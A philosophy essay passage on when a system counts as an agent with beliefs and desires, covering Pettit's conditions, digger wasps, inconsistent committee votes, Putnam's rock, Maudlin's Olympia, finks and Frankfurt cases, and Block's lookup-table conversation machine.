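A robot with one unchangeable goal is a problem for the desire test. According to *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023), a system can be an agent even if it is so simple that it has only one goal. We could still ask what such a robot would do if its engineers had given it another goal. If its picture of the kitchen could have guided it to the sink as well as to the bin, we have a good reason to treat its beliefs and desires as separate states. If the camera signals could only drive the wheels towards the bin, we lack that reason, though the robot might still handle every spoon correctly.

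### Pettit's pattern

Philip Pettit developed an account of agency along these lines in papers from 2009 and 2014. He mainly wanted to know whether groups such as companies and churches can be agents, but he meant his conditions to apply to any system.

Pettit uses "behaviour" to mean what a system does in actual situations and what it would do in counterfactual ones. A film of the kitchen robot therefore records only a small part of its behaviour. The robot and the coin-tossing machine behave differently in this sense even if they make the same ten turns, because they would do different things if the spoon were elsewhere.

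On Pettit's account, an agent's behaviour has to show a purposive-representational pattern. The agent has purposes, forms representations of its surroundings, and acts in ways that would further those purposes if the representations were true. It has to be reliable both in forming the representations and in acting on them.

Reliable systems still fail sometimes, and Pettit allows for failures that are systematic rather than random. His bottle-righting robot, for example, may misjudge a bottle's position in certain lighting or knock a bottle off the edge of the table while trying to stand it up. We can identify bad lighting and table edges without first checking whether the robot failed. If it missed one bottle in three and the missed bottles had nothing in common, we would have less reason to say it was trying to set them all upright.

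Pettit requires reliability in circumstances that are normal "by independent criteria" because if "normal" just meant "whenever the system succeeds", everything would be reliable in normal circumstances. Even the coin-tossing machine would count as reliable, since it always finds the spoon when the coin falls the right way.

Pettit also requires contextual resilience, which means the pattern has to survive changes in the system's context. A sunflower reliably turns to follow the sun, but Pettit thinks it would be implausible to call it an agent, because a change in the sun's angle is too slight a variation. An agent has to pursue its goal in situations that differ more than that, and change its methods to suit them. Pettit adds another condition, variable realization, which concerns changes in the parts that produce the pattern.

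### The wasp and the glider

Pettit uses the Sphex, a digger wasp, as one example of a system that falls short. In the usual story, she brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, then comes out and drags it in. (In Pettit's version, she carries eggs.) If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. The experimenter can repeat this forty times without the wasp ever pulling the cricket straight in.

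Her checking now looks like a fixed routine rather than sensible caution. If she checked the burrow because she wanted to know whether it was safe, one or two checks would be enough. Her behaviour fits that description only as long as nobody interferes.

But the story is misleading about real wasps. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. In the same work, Fabre described another colony of the same species whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on three days with a related wasp, which abandoned the routine after four to seven repetitions.

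The largest test Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different positions around the burrow. Twelve of the wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought that even the repetition was probably useful, since prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

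Digger wasps do much better on other variations. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends studied a species that looks after several nests at once. The wasp inspects a nest, then brings more or fewer caterpillars depending on how many are left and how much the larva has grown. Baerends changed the contents of artificial plaster nests and confirmed that the visits were inspections. One inspection can affect what she does for the rest of the day and even the next, so she must be using stored information about the nest.

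Pettit's example therefore works better for the imaginary wasp than for the real one. A creature that would repeat the check forever, and was just as rigid in everything else, would not be resilient enough to be an agent. Real wasps are rigid in one small part of their behaviour, to a degree that varies between individuals, and flexible in others.

Pettit's other example of a failure is a pattern in the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Dennett used. The game's best-known moving pattern is the glider, a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. If a glider is heading for a stationary block of cells, an observer could say that it wants to reach the block. But if we moved the block aside, the glider would continue along its diagonal and miss, and a few stray live cells in its path could destroy it. Its movement is lawlike, but the supposed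 goal doesn't help to predict where it would go.

### A committee that is consistent by luck

The same distinction applies to groups. Pettit considers an assembly that votes on *p*, on *q*, and on "*p* and *q*", and adopts the majority view on each. Suppose the assembly is a housing cooperative's three-person committee, *p* is that the roof needs replacing, and *q* is that the cooperative can afford a new one.

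| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee's beliefs are inconsistent, even though each member's beliefs are consistent. It believes that the roof needs replacing and that there is money to replace it, but it denies that both are true. Nobody could say what the committee should do about the roof, given those beliefs.

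Inconsistency is uncommon. Each of the three members, if consistent, can accept both *p* and *q*, only *p*, only *q*, or neither, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of views. If at least two members accept both, the committee accepts all three propositions and is consistent. If nobody accepts both, *p* and *q* together get at most three "yes" votes, and majorities for both would take four. So the committee is inconsistent only when exactly one member accepts both, another accepts only *p*, and the third accepts only *q*. Three people can fill those positions in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, which leaves 58 combinations with a consistent result.

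Nothing about this committee's organisation makes it consistent, though an observer who watched it for a while could easily think that it was taking care to be. It is consistent when its members' opinions happen to fall in one of the 58 ways, and it would have been inconsistent if they had fallen in one of the other six.

In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculated how the risk of collective inconsistency changes with group size and the spread of opinion. The model assumes that members form their views independently and with the same probabilities. For three members, with all four views equally likely, the risk is 9.4 per cent (6 in 64).

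| Chance that a member accepts both / only *p* / only *q* / neither | 3 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 21.6% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 11.8% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12.2% | 42.0% | 26.3% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13.2% | 15.6% | 0.1% |

In a large assembly, the share of members who hold each view will be close to that view's probability. If 49 per cent accept both *p* and *q*, and about 69 per cent accept each one, the assembly will probably contradict itself, with majorities for *p* and for *q* but not for "*p* and *q*". If 51 per cent accept both instead, a consistent result is more likely than not.

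The bottom row is the hardest case for the view that reliability is enough. An assembly of 1,001 people with those opinions would be consistent 99.9 per cent of the time, but this is because most of its members already accept both propositions. The same voting rule will almost always produce a contradiction in an assembly with the opinions in the second row. People set up assemblies to settle questions on which opinions differ and change, so the range of variations should surely include a change of opinion.

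Real votes can come close to this. List cites a study of three environmental propositions on the 1990 California ballot, in which fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters supported the combination of results that won. Voters would presumably have rejected that combination in a further vote on it as a whole.

### Making consistency deliberate

Pettit suggests a "straw-vote" procedure to fix the problem:

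1. The members vote on the next proposition.
2. They check the result against the results they have already adopted.
3. If it is consistent with them, they adopt it provisionally.
4. If it is not, they identify the smallest set of results that conflict.
5. They discuss these and reject at least one.

Ann, Ben and Cara would adopt *p* and then *q*, and notice the conflict when the majority rejected "*p* and *q*". They could decide that the roof will last another year, that they don't have the money, or that they should replace the roof. Each decision would go against one of the majorities.

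In the other 58 cases, the members would never get past step 3, so a committee that used this procedure and one that didn't could keep identical minutes for years. But if opinions had fallen in one of the six bad ways, the committee with the procedure would have noticed and done something about it, so its consistency no longer depends on how opinions happen to fall.

The procedure doesn't guarantee a decision. Pettit accepts that the members might all refuse to revise their votes, in which case the group would fail as an agent and might have to dissolve. A more mechanical solution is for the committee to vote only on *p* and *q* and work out "*p* and *q*" from the results. This gives a consistent answer in all 64 cases without any discussion.

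But Moen points out in *Redundant Group Agency* that consistent groups can still form false beliefs when their members vote strategically. Suppose the committee uses the mechanical rule. Ben thinks that the roof needs replacing but that the cooperative can't afford it, and he knows that Ann and Cara will outvote him about the money. To stop the project, he votes that the roof is fine. Cara believes it is fine and votes the same way, so the committee concludes that the roof doesn't need replacing, though two of its three members believe it does.

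Ben would have voted the same way if the roof really had been fine. The committee would therefore have reached the same conclusion whatever the roof's condition, so it fails the counterfactual test even though it never contradicts itself. Moen argues that we can explain such a result only by treating the members as separate agents, and that treating groups as agents is reliable only in ideal circumstances. How much this weakens Pettit's view depends on how often members vote strategically. A company whose staff usually report what they believe could still respond to most changes in its market.

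### How much variation is enough?

The counterfactual test can be applied only after someone chooses the range of variations to consider. Almost anything can adjust to some changes, as a sunflower does when it follows the sun across the sky. But nothing can adjust to all of them, and even the most capable person is helpless without oxygen.

Pettit describes several strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water and form a chain to reach it. They act together, and we can describe what they want and believe. But nothing about the group's organisation determines what it would have done with a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan those people would have thought of. A company, however, has procedures for working out what to do when circumstances change, so Pettit thinks there are facts about how it would respond, at least in the situations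 it is organised to cope with.

That restriction is reasonable, since we would still count a bakery as an agent if it had no plan for an asteroid strike. But it is not enough, because a sunflower and a coat hook also cope very well with the situations that their own organisation equips them for. The range must also have a minimum width, and to set it Pettit relies on intuition about which variations are significant.

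The number of variations matters less than how much the situations differ in what they require the system to do. A sunflower might respond correctly to the sun at infinitely many angles, and a spoon can lie in infinitely many places on a kitchen floor, so counting the variations wouldn't supply a minimum. Following the sun takes the same kind of movement every time, but clearing a floor may mean driving around a chair, waiting for somebody to move, or picking up a wet cloth instead of a spoon. It is hard to say exactly when two situations require different things, and people with different interests might divide them up differently.

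Even if the choice of range depends on people's interests, whether a system would pass the test across a specified range is an objective matter. Similarly, "waterproof" is a vague description of a watch, but whether the watch keeps water out at a depth of 50 metres is a precise question, and the answer doesn't depend on the buyer's interests. This only partly answers the worry that agency depends on people's interests, because it doesn't settle how wide a range of variations a system has to cover before we call it an agent without qualification.

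Pettit admits that he cannot say where that threshold lies. Some cases are still clear, just as a sand dune is clearly a heap even though we can't say how many grains make one. The coin-tossing machine fails as soon as we move the spoon, so it falls below any reasonable threshold. But real digger wasps, which care for their nests flexibly but sometimes have trouble with crickets, may not fall definitely on either side.

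Agency seems to come in degrees, with a system being more of an agent the more variation it can handle. The counterfactual test can rank two systems this way when one copes with everything the other does and more. For example, a robot that clears any floor is more flexible than one that clears only the kitchen. But the test doesn't always give an answer when each system handles things the other can't. A chess program responds well to more positions than anyone could list but would do nothing about a spoon on the floor, while a wasp handles growing larvae and steep slopes but cannot play chess. A system can also be clumsy over a very wide range, as people often are, or nearly perfect over a narrow one. Ranking all these systems on a single scale would require deciding how much reliability is worth how much range, which the counterfactual test doesn't settle.

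## Whether unrealised possibilities can matter

The counterfactual test depends on events that never happened, such as a spoon landing or someone setting up a mirror. Ignoring such possibilities altogether leads to very strange results, though there are two reasonable objections to the test. One is that only what actually happens inside a system can make it an agent. The other is that the test might be too strict, since a real agent could fail it because of a nearby device that never did anything.

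### A rock that runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system that is open to outside influences realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state comes next. John Searle made a similar argument, and Shagrir cites his example of a wall that supposedly runs the word processor WordStar.

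Suppose the kitchen robot's program cycles through four states, Search, Approach, Grip and Drop, in that order. Meanwhile, a rock sits on the windowsill for eight minutes. Light, heat and vibration keep changing it slightly, so its exact physical condition never repeats. Let r1 stand for all the conditions it passes through in the first minute, r2 for those in the second, and so on.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
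|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 | r7 | r8 |
| Label | Search | Approach | Grip | Drop | Search | Approach | Grip | Drop |

We define Search as "r1 or r5", Approach as "r2 or r6", Grip as "r3 or r7" and Drop as "r4 or r8". Whenever the rock was in Search, it went into Approach next, and the other states also followed in the right order. By this standard the rock ran the robot's program, and the same method would work for any other program.

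Inner states can be labelled to order, just as descriptions of behaviour can be made to order. If going through a suitably labelled sequence of states were enough to have beliefs and desires, the rock would have them. Putnam concluded that computational organisation cannot be the basis of a theory of mind. Searle, writing in The New York Review of Books, concluded that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers, because almost anything can be described as a computer.

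Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that labelling one actual sequence is not enough. A system runs the program only if it would go from Search to Approach however it came to be in Search. The rock fails because its sequence depended on what happened around it. If someone had opened the oven in the second minute, the rock would have gone into some other condition, which might have had no label.

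The rock also has nothing corresponding to the parts of a program that a particular run doesn't use. Suppose the robot's program includes a Low Battery state, which leads to a Dock state, but the battery was full all morning. Putnam's method gives Low Battery no counterpart in the rock. If we picked a counterpart arbitrarily, we would have no reason to think the rock would go from it to Dock.

Putnam objected that counterfactuals, at least on Lewis's account, rest on a vague notion of similarity between possible situations. Chalmers avoids this problem by requiring the right transition to be lawlike, so that it occurs in all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in the relevant state, whether or not they resemble the actual one.

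One could instead refuse to count "r1 or r5" as a genuine state. Lewis could have done this, since he thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states can rule out such states.

But Chalmers also shows that his own requirement is too easy to meet for programs that take no input. Suppose a rock contains a reliable clock, such as steady radioactive decay, and a "dial", such as a scratch that could have been in any of several places and stays where it is. We can then match the program's unused states to what the clock would have done under other settings of the dial, which makes all the required counterfactuals true.

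Programs with input are harder to imitate because they branch. The robot has to go from Search to Approach if the camera shows a spoon and stay in Search if it doesn't. Chalmers compares a system that can follow only one path to a wind-up toy or a videotape of somebody's life.

Branching correctly on different inputs is not enough for a system to run a particular program. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. If we add a dial and an input recorder to the first machine, we can label its states so that it meets all the requirements for running the second machine's program. Chalmers therefore requires a system's states to have separate parts, in separate physical regions, which could vary independently. If the robot's state had ten parts with three possible settings each, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049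 combinations, and the parts would have to interact correctly in every one. Only a few of these combinations would occur on any particular morning, so the difference between the robot and the rock lies almost entirely in what would have happened in the others.

### Machinery that never moves

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) describes an imaginary machine that makes this reliance on unrealised possibilities look suspicious. Maudlin argues against the theory that a system is conscious because it runs the right program.

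The construction starts with Klara, a clockwork machine that supposedly has a toothache while running a certain program on a certain input. Her memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them on this run, using two troughs joined by a pipe wherever she would return to an earlier one.

A much simpler machine can make the same changes to the troughs. A mechanical arm travels from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others according to a fixed arrangement of hoses and rods. The arm would do the same thing whatever the troughs held, so nobody who believes in the computational theory would say that it is running Klara's program.

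Maudlin then adds the missing counterfactuals. Each trough gets a float, set at the level the water should be at when the arm arrives. A chain connects the float to a spare copy of Klara, and a block of wood holds the copy in the state Klara would have reached by that step. If the water were at the wrong level, the float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and the copy would take over while the arm stopped. The whole assembly, which Maudlin calls Olympia, would respond to every possible input exactly as Klara would, so it counts as running the program. But on the original input no float moves, and the copies of Klara stay still.

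If the theory is right, Olympia has a toothache and the bare arm does not, even though the same physical activity takes place in both. Maudlin thinks that what a person feels at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time, and that motionless machinery cannot add a toothache to it. Maudlin imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, where it touches none of them. The copies would now jam if anything released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program. In another version, the chains slowly rust until they would break if a float pulled them. The theory implies that the toothache vanishes at some point, although the machine's activity has not changed.

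One reply is that a difference in counterfactuals is itself a difference in the physical process. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove pins that the ball never goes near, the ball will follow the same path, and a physicist will explain that path in the same way. Removing the pins changes only the paths the ball would have taken after a different push.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines a robot that supposedly has experiences and is looking at a red square. He removes the program branches that the robot doesn't take, one at a time, until only a single fixed sequence remains. The robot reports a red square throughout. If the full program gave it an experience of red and the fixed sequence doesn't, the experience must have faded or disappeared when Bishop removed instructions that the robot was never going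 to use. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that if any robot has experiences because of its program, every open physical system has experiences too. He takes this as a refutation of functionalism about experience.

Chalmers objects that the final robot, unlike the original, is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop replies that a broken camera link could make the original insensitive too, by feeding it the image of a red square all day, without changing its experience. But the original robot would still respond differently if its image store held something else. Chalmers makes the same point about people whose senses don't work. Their brains would still respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex, so they have not lost the sensitivity that he thinks matters.

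Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to defend the computational theory by weakening its requirements. On Klein's account, whether a system is computing depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries out the computation. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, and the motionless copies of Klara are not needed. This removes the problem with the pieces of metal, but it doesn't explain why the bare arm doesn't count as running the program on its one input. Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's proposal fails to protect these theories from Maudlin's and Bishop's objections.

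### From toothaches to beliefs

The argument about Olympia is weaker when applied to beliefs and desires. A toothache happens at a particular time, but a belief that the shop shuts at six can last for years, even while the believer is asleep, and it is that belief largely because of what the person would do if they needed milk or somebody asked. So it is not strange for a belief to depend on things that never happen. If someone wedges a door shut, it can no longer open, even if nobody ever tries the handle. Likewise, the pieces of metal could change what Olympia believes without changing what happens inside her on a particular run.

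Maudlin anticipates this reply and accepts that intelligence and understanding seem more dispositional than consciousness. But they also show up in particular acts. If Olympia's program produced sentences, she would supposedly mean them when the pieces of metal are out of the way but not when they are in place, even though she produces the same sentences by the same movements. Maudlin finds this as implausible as the disappearing toothache.

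Having a belief is different from acting on it. The copies of Klara may be enough to give Olympia a disposition to respond sensibly to a different input, and someone could describe that disposition as a belief. But the copies had no part in producing the sentence she actually produced. The fact that other machinery would have taken over in other circumstances is not enough to show that a belief governed a particular act.

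Maudlin proposes that the physical activity itself should directly support the counterfactuals that matter to the mind. An ordinary kitchen robot meets this condition because the camera and circuits that guided it to the spoon by the stove would also have guided it to a spoon by the window. The proposal is compatible with Chalmers's reply to Putnam, because the rock lacks the right counterfactuals, while Olympia has them without its activity directly supporting them.

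### Finks and masks

An idle device can also make a counterfactual false without affecting what actually happens. Philosophers know this problem from work on dispositions such as fragility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted a simple conditional analysis:

An object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred.

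In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample, the "electro-fink". Suppose a live wire is one disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. An electro-fink attached to a dead wire detects that a conductor is about to touch it and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would therefore conduct if touched, but until then it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it.

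Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described cases in which a disposition remains but something blocks its effect. Johnston calls the obstacle a mask and Bird calls it an antidote. For example, a glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if struck. Lewis added a mimic, the Hater of Styrofoam, who tears up a styrofoam dish whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck.

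| Case | Does it have the disposition? | Would it respond that way? |
|---|---|---|
| Dead wire with an electro-fink | No | Yes |
| Live wire with a reversed electro-fink | Yes | No |
| Fragile glass in packing material | Yes | No |
| Styrofoam dish near the Hater | No | Yes |

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the middle column. They argue that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but not disposed to break when struck, and that the simple analysis gives the right answer about both dispositions. A drawback is that what a thing is disposed to do then depends on what happens to be near it. Two wires could be physically identical, yet one would be live and the other dead because of a device that has never been switched on.

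### An intervener who never intervenes

The same structure appears in Harry Frankfurt's 1969 argument that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. *Finking Frankfurt* (Cohen and Handfield, 2007) gives a version with characters from *Hamlet*. Laertes is about to stab Hamlet. Claudius, who badly wants this to happen, has put a device in Laertes' brain that will force him to go through with it if he seems about to change his mind. Laertes doesn't waver, so Claudius never uses the device.

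An obvious belief-desire description is that Laertes wants revenge for his father's death and believes that Hamlet caused it. To test this description, we ask what he would have done if he had learned at the last moment that somebody else was to blame. It predicts that he would have put down his sword, but the device would have made him stab Hamlet anyway. He therefore fails the simple test, even though he seems to act on his own beliefs and desires as much as anyone does.

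The test cannot be defended by saying that stabbing Hamlet would then have been the only act available to him, and so trivially the best one. By that reasoning, a stone rolling downhill would always do the best thing available and pass every test.

In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy argues that there is no principled reason to ignore all interveners who never act. A "Frankfurt enabler" stands ready to help an agent do something rather than to prevent it. For example, someone might be too frightened to enter deep water but have an implant that would calm her if she tried to rescue a drowning child. She seems able to rescue the child even while the implant is idle. If she is, devices that have done nothing sometimes affect what an agent is able to do.

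This objection concerns capacities, and it is weaker against the claim that Laertes acted on his own beliefs. The implant might well affect what the woman could do at the shore, but it doesn't affect why she bought a sandwich on the way there.

### Three ways to repair the test

Lewis's repair for dispositions is to look for a cause inside the object. Leaving out some details, his analysis is:

An object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M.

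An intrinsic property is one that any perfect duplicate of the object would share, wherever it was. In the live wire, B might be the property of having free electrons. The wire would conduct if it kept them while a conductor touched it, so it is live even with a reversed electro-fink attached. Michael Smith treats Laertes similarly. He says we should "abstract away" from everything outside the relevant features of Laertes's brain, including Claudius and his device. If those features had stayed as they were and Laertes had learned the truth, he would have put down the sword.

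This handles a device that rewires Laertes' brain, but not one that leaves his reasoning alone and seizes control of his arm. The second device is a mask, like the packing around the wrapped glass, which keeps its molecular structure but doesn't break when struck. Lewis suggested that we could specify circumstances that exclude packing. But then he could no longer easily say that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck, though an unwrapped duplicate is. This conflicts with his assumption that dispositions are intrinsic.

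The repair also depends on where the agent's boundary lies. Cohen and Handfield discuss Frankfurt's "willing addict", who takes a drug because she wants to and never goes without it long enough to discover that she is addicted. If she tried to stop, her craving would force her to take it. Like Claudius's device, her addiction never intervenes, but it is part of her. Cohen and Handfield argue that an intrinsic feature of this kind removes a disposition rather than masking or finking it, so she has no disposition to refrain. They use this against Smith's account of responsibility, but it is also a problem for the counterfactual test, because the addict seems to act on her own beliefs and desires just as much as Laertes does. It would be similarly odd if an unused override stopped a kitchen robot from being an agent when it was soldered to the main circuit board, but not when it was kept in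 a box across the room.

Another repair is to ask only what the system would do in normal conditions. Laertes passes this test because a murderous king with a remote control is not a normal condition. But if "normal" means "usual", normal conditions can include interference. People routinely pack fragile glasses to keep them from breaking, and a manufacturer could put the same override in every robot it sells. If "normal" means "without interference", we need to say what interference is. Pettit's demand for independent criteria rules out defining it as whatever prevents the predicted behaviour, but doesn't specify those criteria.

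The most promising repair is to hold fixed the mechanism that actually produced the behaviour. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made this idea central to their theory of responsibility. We ask what Laertes would have done if he had learned the truth and his ordinary reasoning had still controlled his arm. He would have put down the sword, whether the device would have rewired his brain or only moved his arm. The willing addict also passes this test, because her ordinary choices, not her craving, lead her to take the drug. If those choices stayed in control and she had a good reason to stop, she would stop.

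This version also gives a plausible verdict on Olympia, which passes the simple test but fails this one. The arm alone produced the behaviour on the actual run, and if we keep it as it is and change the water in a trough, the arm carries on as before. The coin-tossing machine still fails.

The drawback is that we can no longer apply the test by looking only at behaviour, even behaviour in every possible situation. Klara and Olympia would respond identically to every input, so to tell them apart we have to know which parts were working. Dennett would object, because he thinks reliable patterns in behaviour are enough for belief.

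We also have to decide how to describe the mechanism. If we describe Laertes' mechanism as "reasoning that ends in a stabbing", holding it fixed guarantees that he stabs Hamlet, so he fails the test whatever he believes. If we describe it as "whatever goes on in his head", it includes the device. "Ordinary reasoning" seems about right, but we chose it partly because it gives the answer we wanted. Counting only the parts that did something on the actual run would be less arbitrary, and it excludes Claudius's device and the copies of Klara. Olympia's floats are still a borderline case, because the arm unlatched each one as it passed but none of them moved.

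## Lookup tables and remote-controlled bodies

An idle device can make a real agent fail the counterfactual test, which suggests the test is too strict. It may also be too lenient. Some imaginary systems would behave sensibly whatever happened, using only the machinery that actually runs them, yet it is hard to believe that they have any beliefs or desires. The best-known example is a machine that looks up everything it says in a list.

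### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacks a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A pass proves little by itself, because it may be luck and judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about 200 lines long, looked for words such as "father" and sent back stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

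Block therefore improves the definition before attacking it. A system now counts as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". By "intelligent" he means that it thinks or reasons at all, not that it is clever. The definition is in effect a counterfactual test for conversation, since it covers everything the judge might have typed as well as what the judge did type.

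His machine meets this definition. It works like this:

1. Take every string of sentences that somebody could type, one after another, within an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is finite too, though enormous.
2. Keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker makes sense. A large team of programmers with a very large grant does the selecting. To keep the replies convincing they imitate one definite person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
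3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

A neater version stores a tree instead of a list. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could come next, and so on. At each turn the machine follows the branch that matches what the judge typed and prints the reply stored there. Both versions are lookup tables, which pair every possible history of inputs with a response that somebody wrote in advance.

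Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though for an hour it can reply to anything as sensibly as Aunt Bertha could. He concludes that a system's actual and potential behaviour are never enough to make it intelligent, because it also matters how the system produces that behaviour. He calls this view psychologism.

Psychologism doesn't require a thinker's internal processing to resemble a human's. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but who turn out to process information quite differently. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they think. He claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour, looking up stored responses, isn't thinking.

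Holding fixed the mechanism that produced the behaviour dealt with Claudius's device, but it doesn't help here. The list produced the machine's replies, and if we keep the list and change the question, the machine gives a different sensible reply. Excluding the entries it never used, as we excluded the idle copies of Klara, would have an absurd consequence. If a woman who knows French spoke only English all day, we would have to ignore her French when asking what she would have said to a visitor from Paris.

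A lookup table could also control a body. Block points out that an intelligent creature's eyes could deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. Only a finite number of such series could occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle catalogue them all. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism* (2007), David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagine a man called Jones and his twin, who has a chip in its head. The chip lists what Jones would do in response to every possible sequence of sensory inputs over 150 years, so the twin would do whatever Jones would do in every situation. Philosophers call such a creature a Blockhead, a name that Jackson invented.

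### The size of the table

Suppose the kitchen robot's camera can distinguish only 20 scenes, and the robot acts ten times each morning. A lookup table for it needs an entry for every sequence of scenes.

| Turn | Possible sequences so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 |
| 10 | 10,240,000,000,000 |

By the tenth turn the tree has about ten trillion branches. All ten turns together need about 10.8 trillion entries, which would fit on a large hard disk at one byte each. But by the twentieth turn the tree would have about 10²⁶ branches.

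A lookup table for conversation would have to be far larger. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test contains about a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. In the tree version, only the judge's fifty sentences create new branches, so the number falls to 10⁷⁵⁰. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

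Block replies that he needs the machine to be logically possible, not buildable, because the definition he attacks was supposed to tell us what intelligence is. If a definition of life implied that some possible paper clip would be alive, we could reject it without having a better one, even if nobody would ever make such a paper clip. He also suggests ways to reduce what the machine must store, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or settling for a machine that performs only as well as most people would after an hour of the test, when they are bored and inattentive. He admits that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

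He also doesn't think the time limit is a problem, because programmers can build a table for a test of any fixed length, and people can't pass a test that lasts 500 years either.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that our intuition about the machine comes from small and familiar cases of the same kind, so we needn't distrust it just because the machine would be bigger than the universe. Someone who can find a square root only by looking it up in a table doesn't fully understand what a square root is. Similarly, someone who can play chess only by asking an expert about every move doesn't understand the game.

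### Echoes

The coin-tossing machine reached the spoon by luck, but the table succeeds because its programmers have already considered whatever the judge might type and written down a good answer. We can therefore rely on the machine's next reply, and we can say what sort of reply it would have given to a different question. Its behaviour fits a description of Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires because the programmers knew what she would say. The argument against accidental fit doesn't apply here, so anyone who denies that the machine is an agent needs another argument.

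Block first suggests that the intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation. Block doesn't think that everything a designed machine does is its designers' work. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and it then made a pun that none of them had thought of, the pun would be its own, even though they had shaped the machine, much as parents shape their children.

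Block compares the machine to a man called Jones (not the twin of the same name), who plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it against the second. He then copies the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones is sure to finish with either one win and one loss or two draws. He would also have had a strong answer to any other move they might have made. But he could do all this without understanding chess. Block heard from the philosopher Georges Rey that somebody had done it.

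A two-way radio also gives sensible replies when there is a sensible person at the other end. As with a remote-controlled body, the question reaches someone who thinks about it before answering, and the radio goes quiet if that person walks away. The lookup table keeps replying without its programmers, who never receive what the judge types and might all have died years ago. For this reason, Block says that the table machine really has the capacity to reply sensibly and the radio doesn't. We can explain the radio's replies by saying that the agent is somewhere else, but by the time the judge sits down, the table may be the only thing left that could be an agent.

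In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. The table would then exist by extraordinary luck, but its replies would be just as dependable, and no programmer would be responsible for them. So the programmers explain why the machine seems intelligent, but their involvement can't be what stops it from being intelligent. Block thinks the problem is that its processing is too simple. It lacks a "richness" that may have something to do with applying general principles, and he wishes he could say more about what that is.

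### Later thoughts and earlier ones

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, who defend commonsense functionalism, try to explain what is wrong with the Blockhead, and they think everyone needs to do so. They reject the idea that it fails to think because everything it does was settled in advance, since the same applies to everyone if determinism is true.

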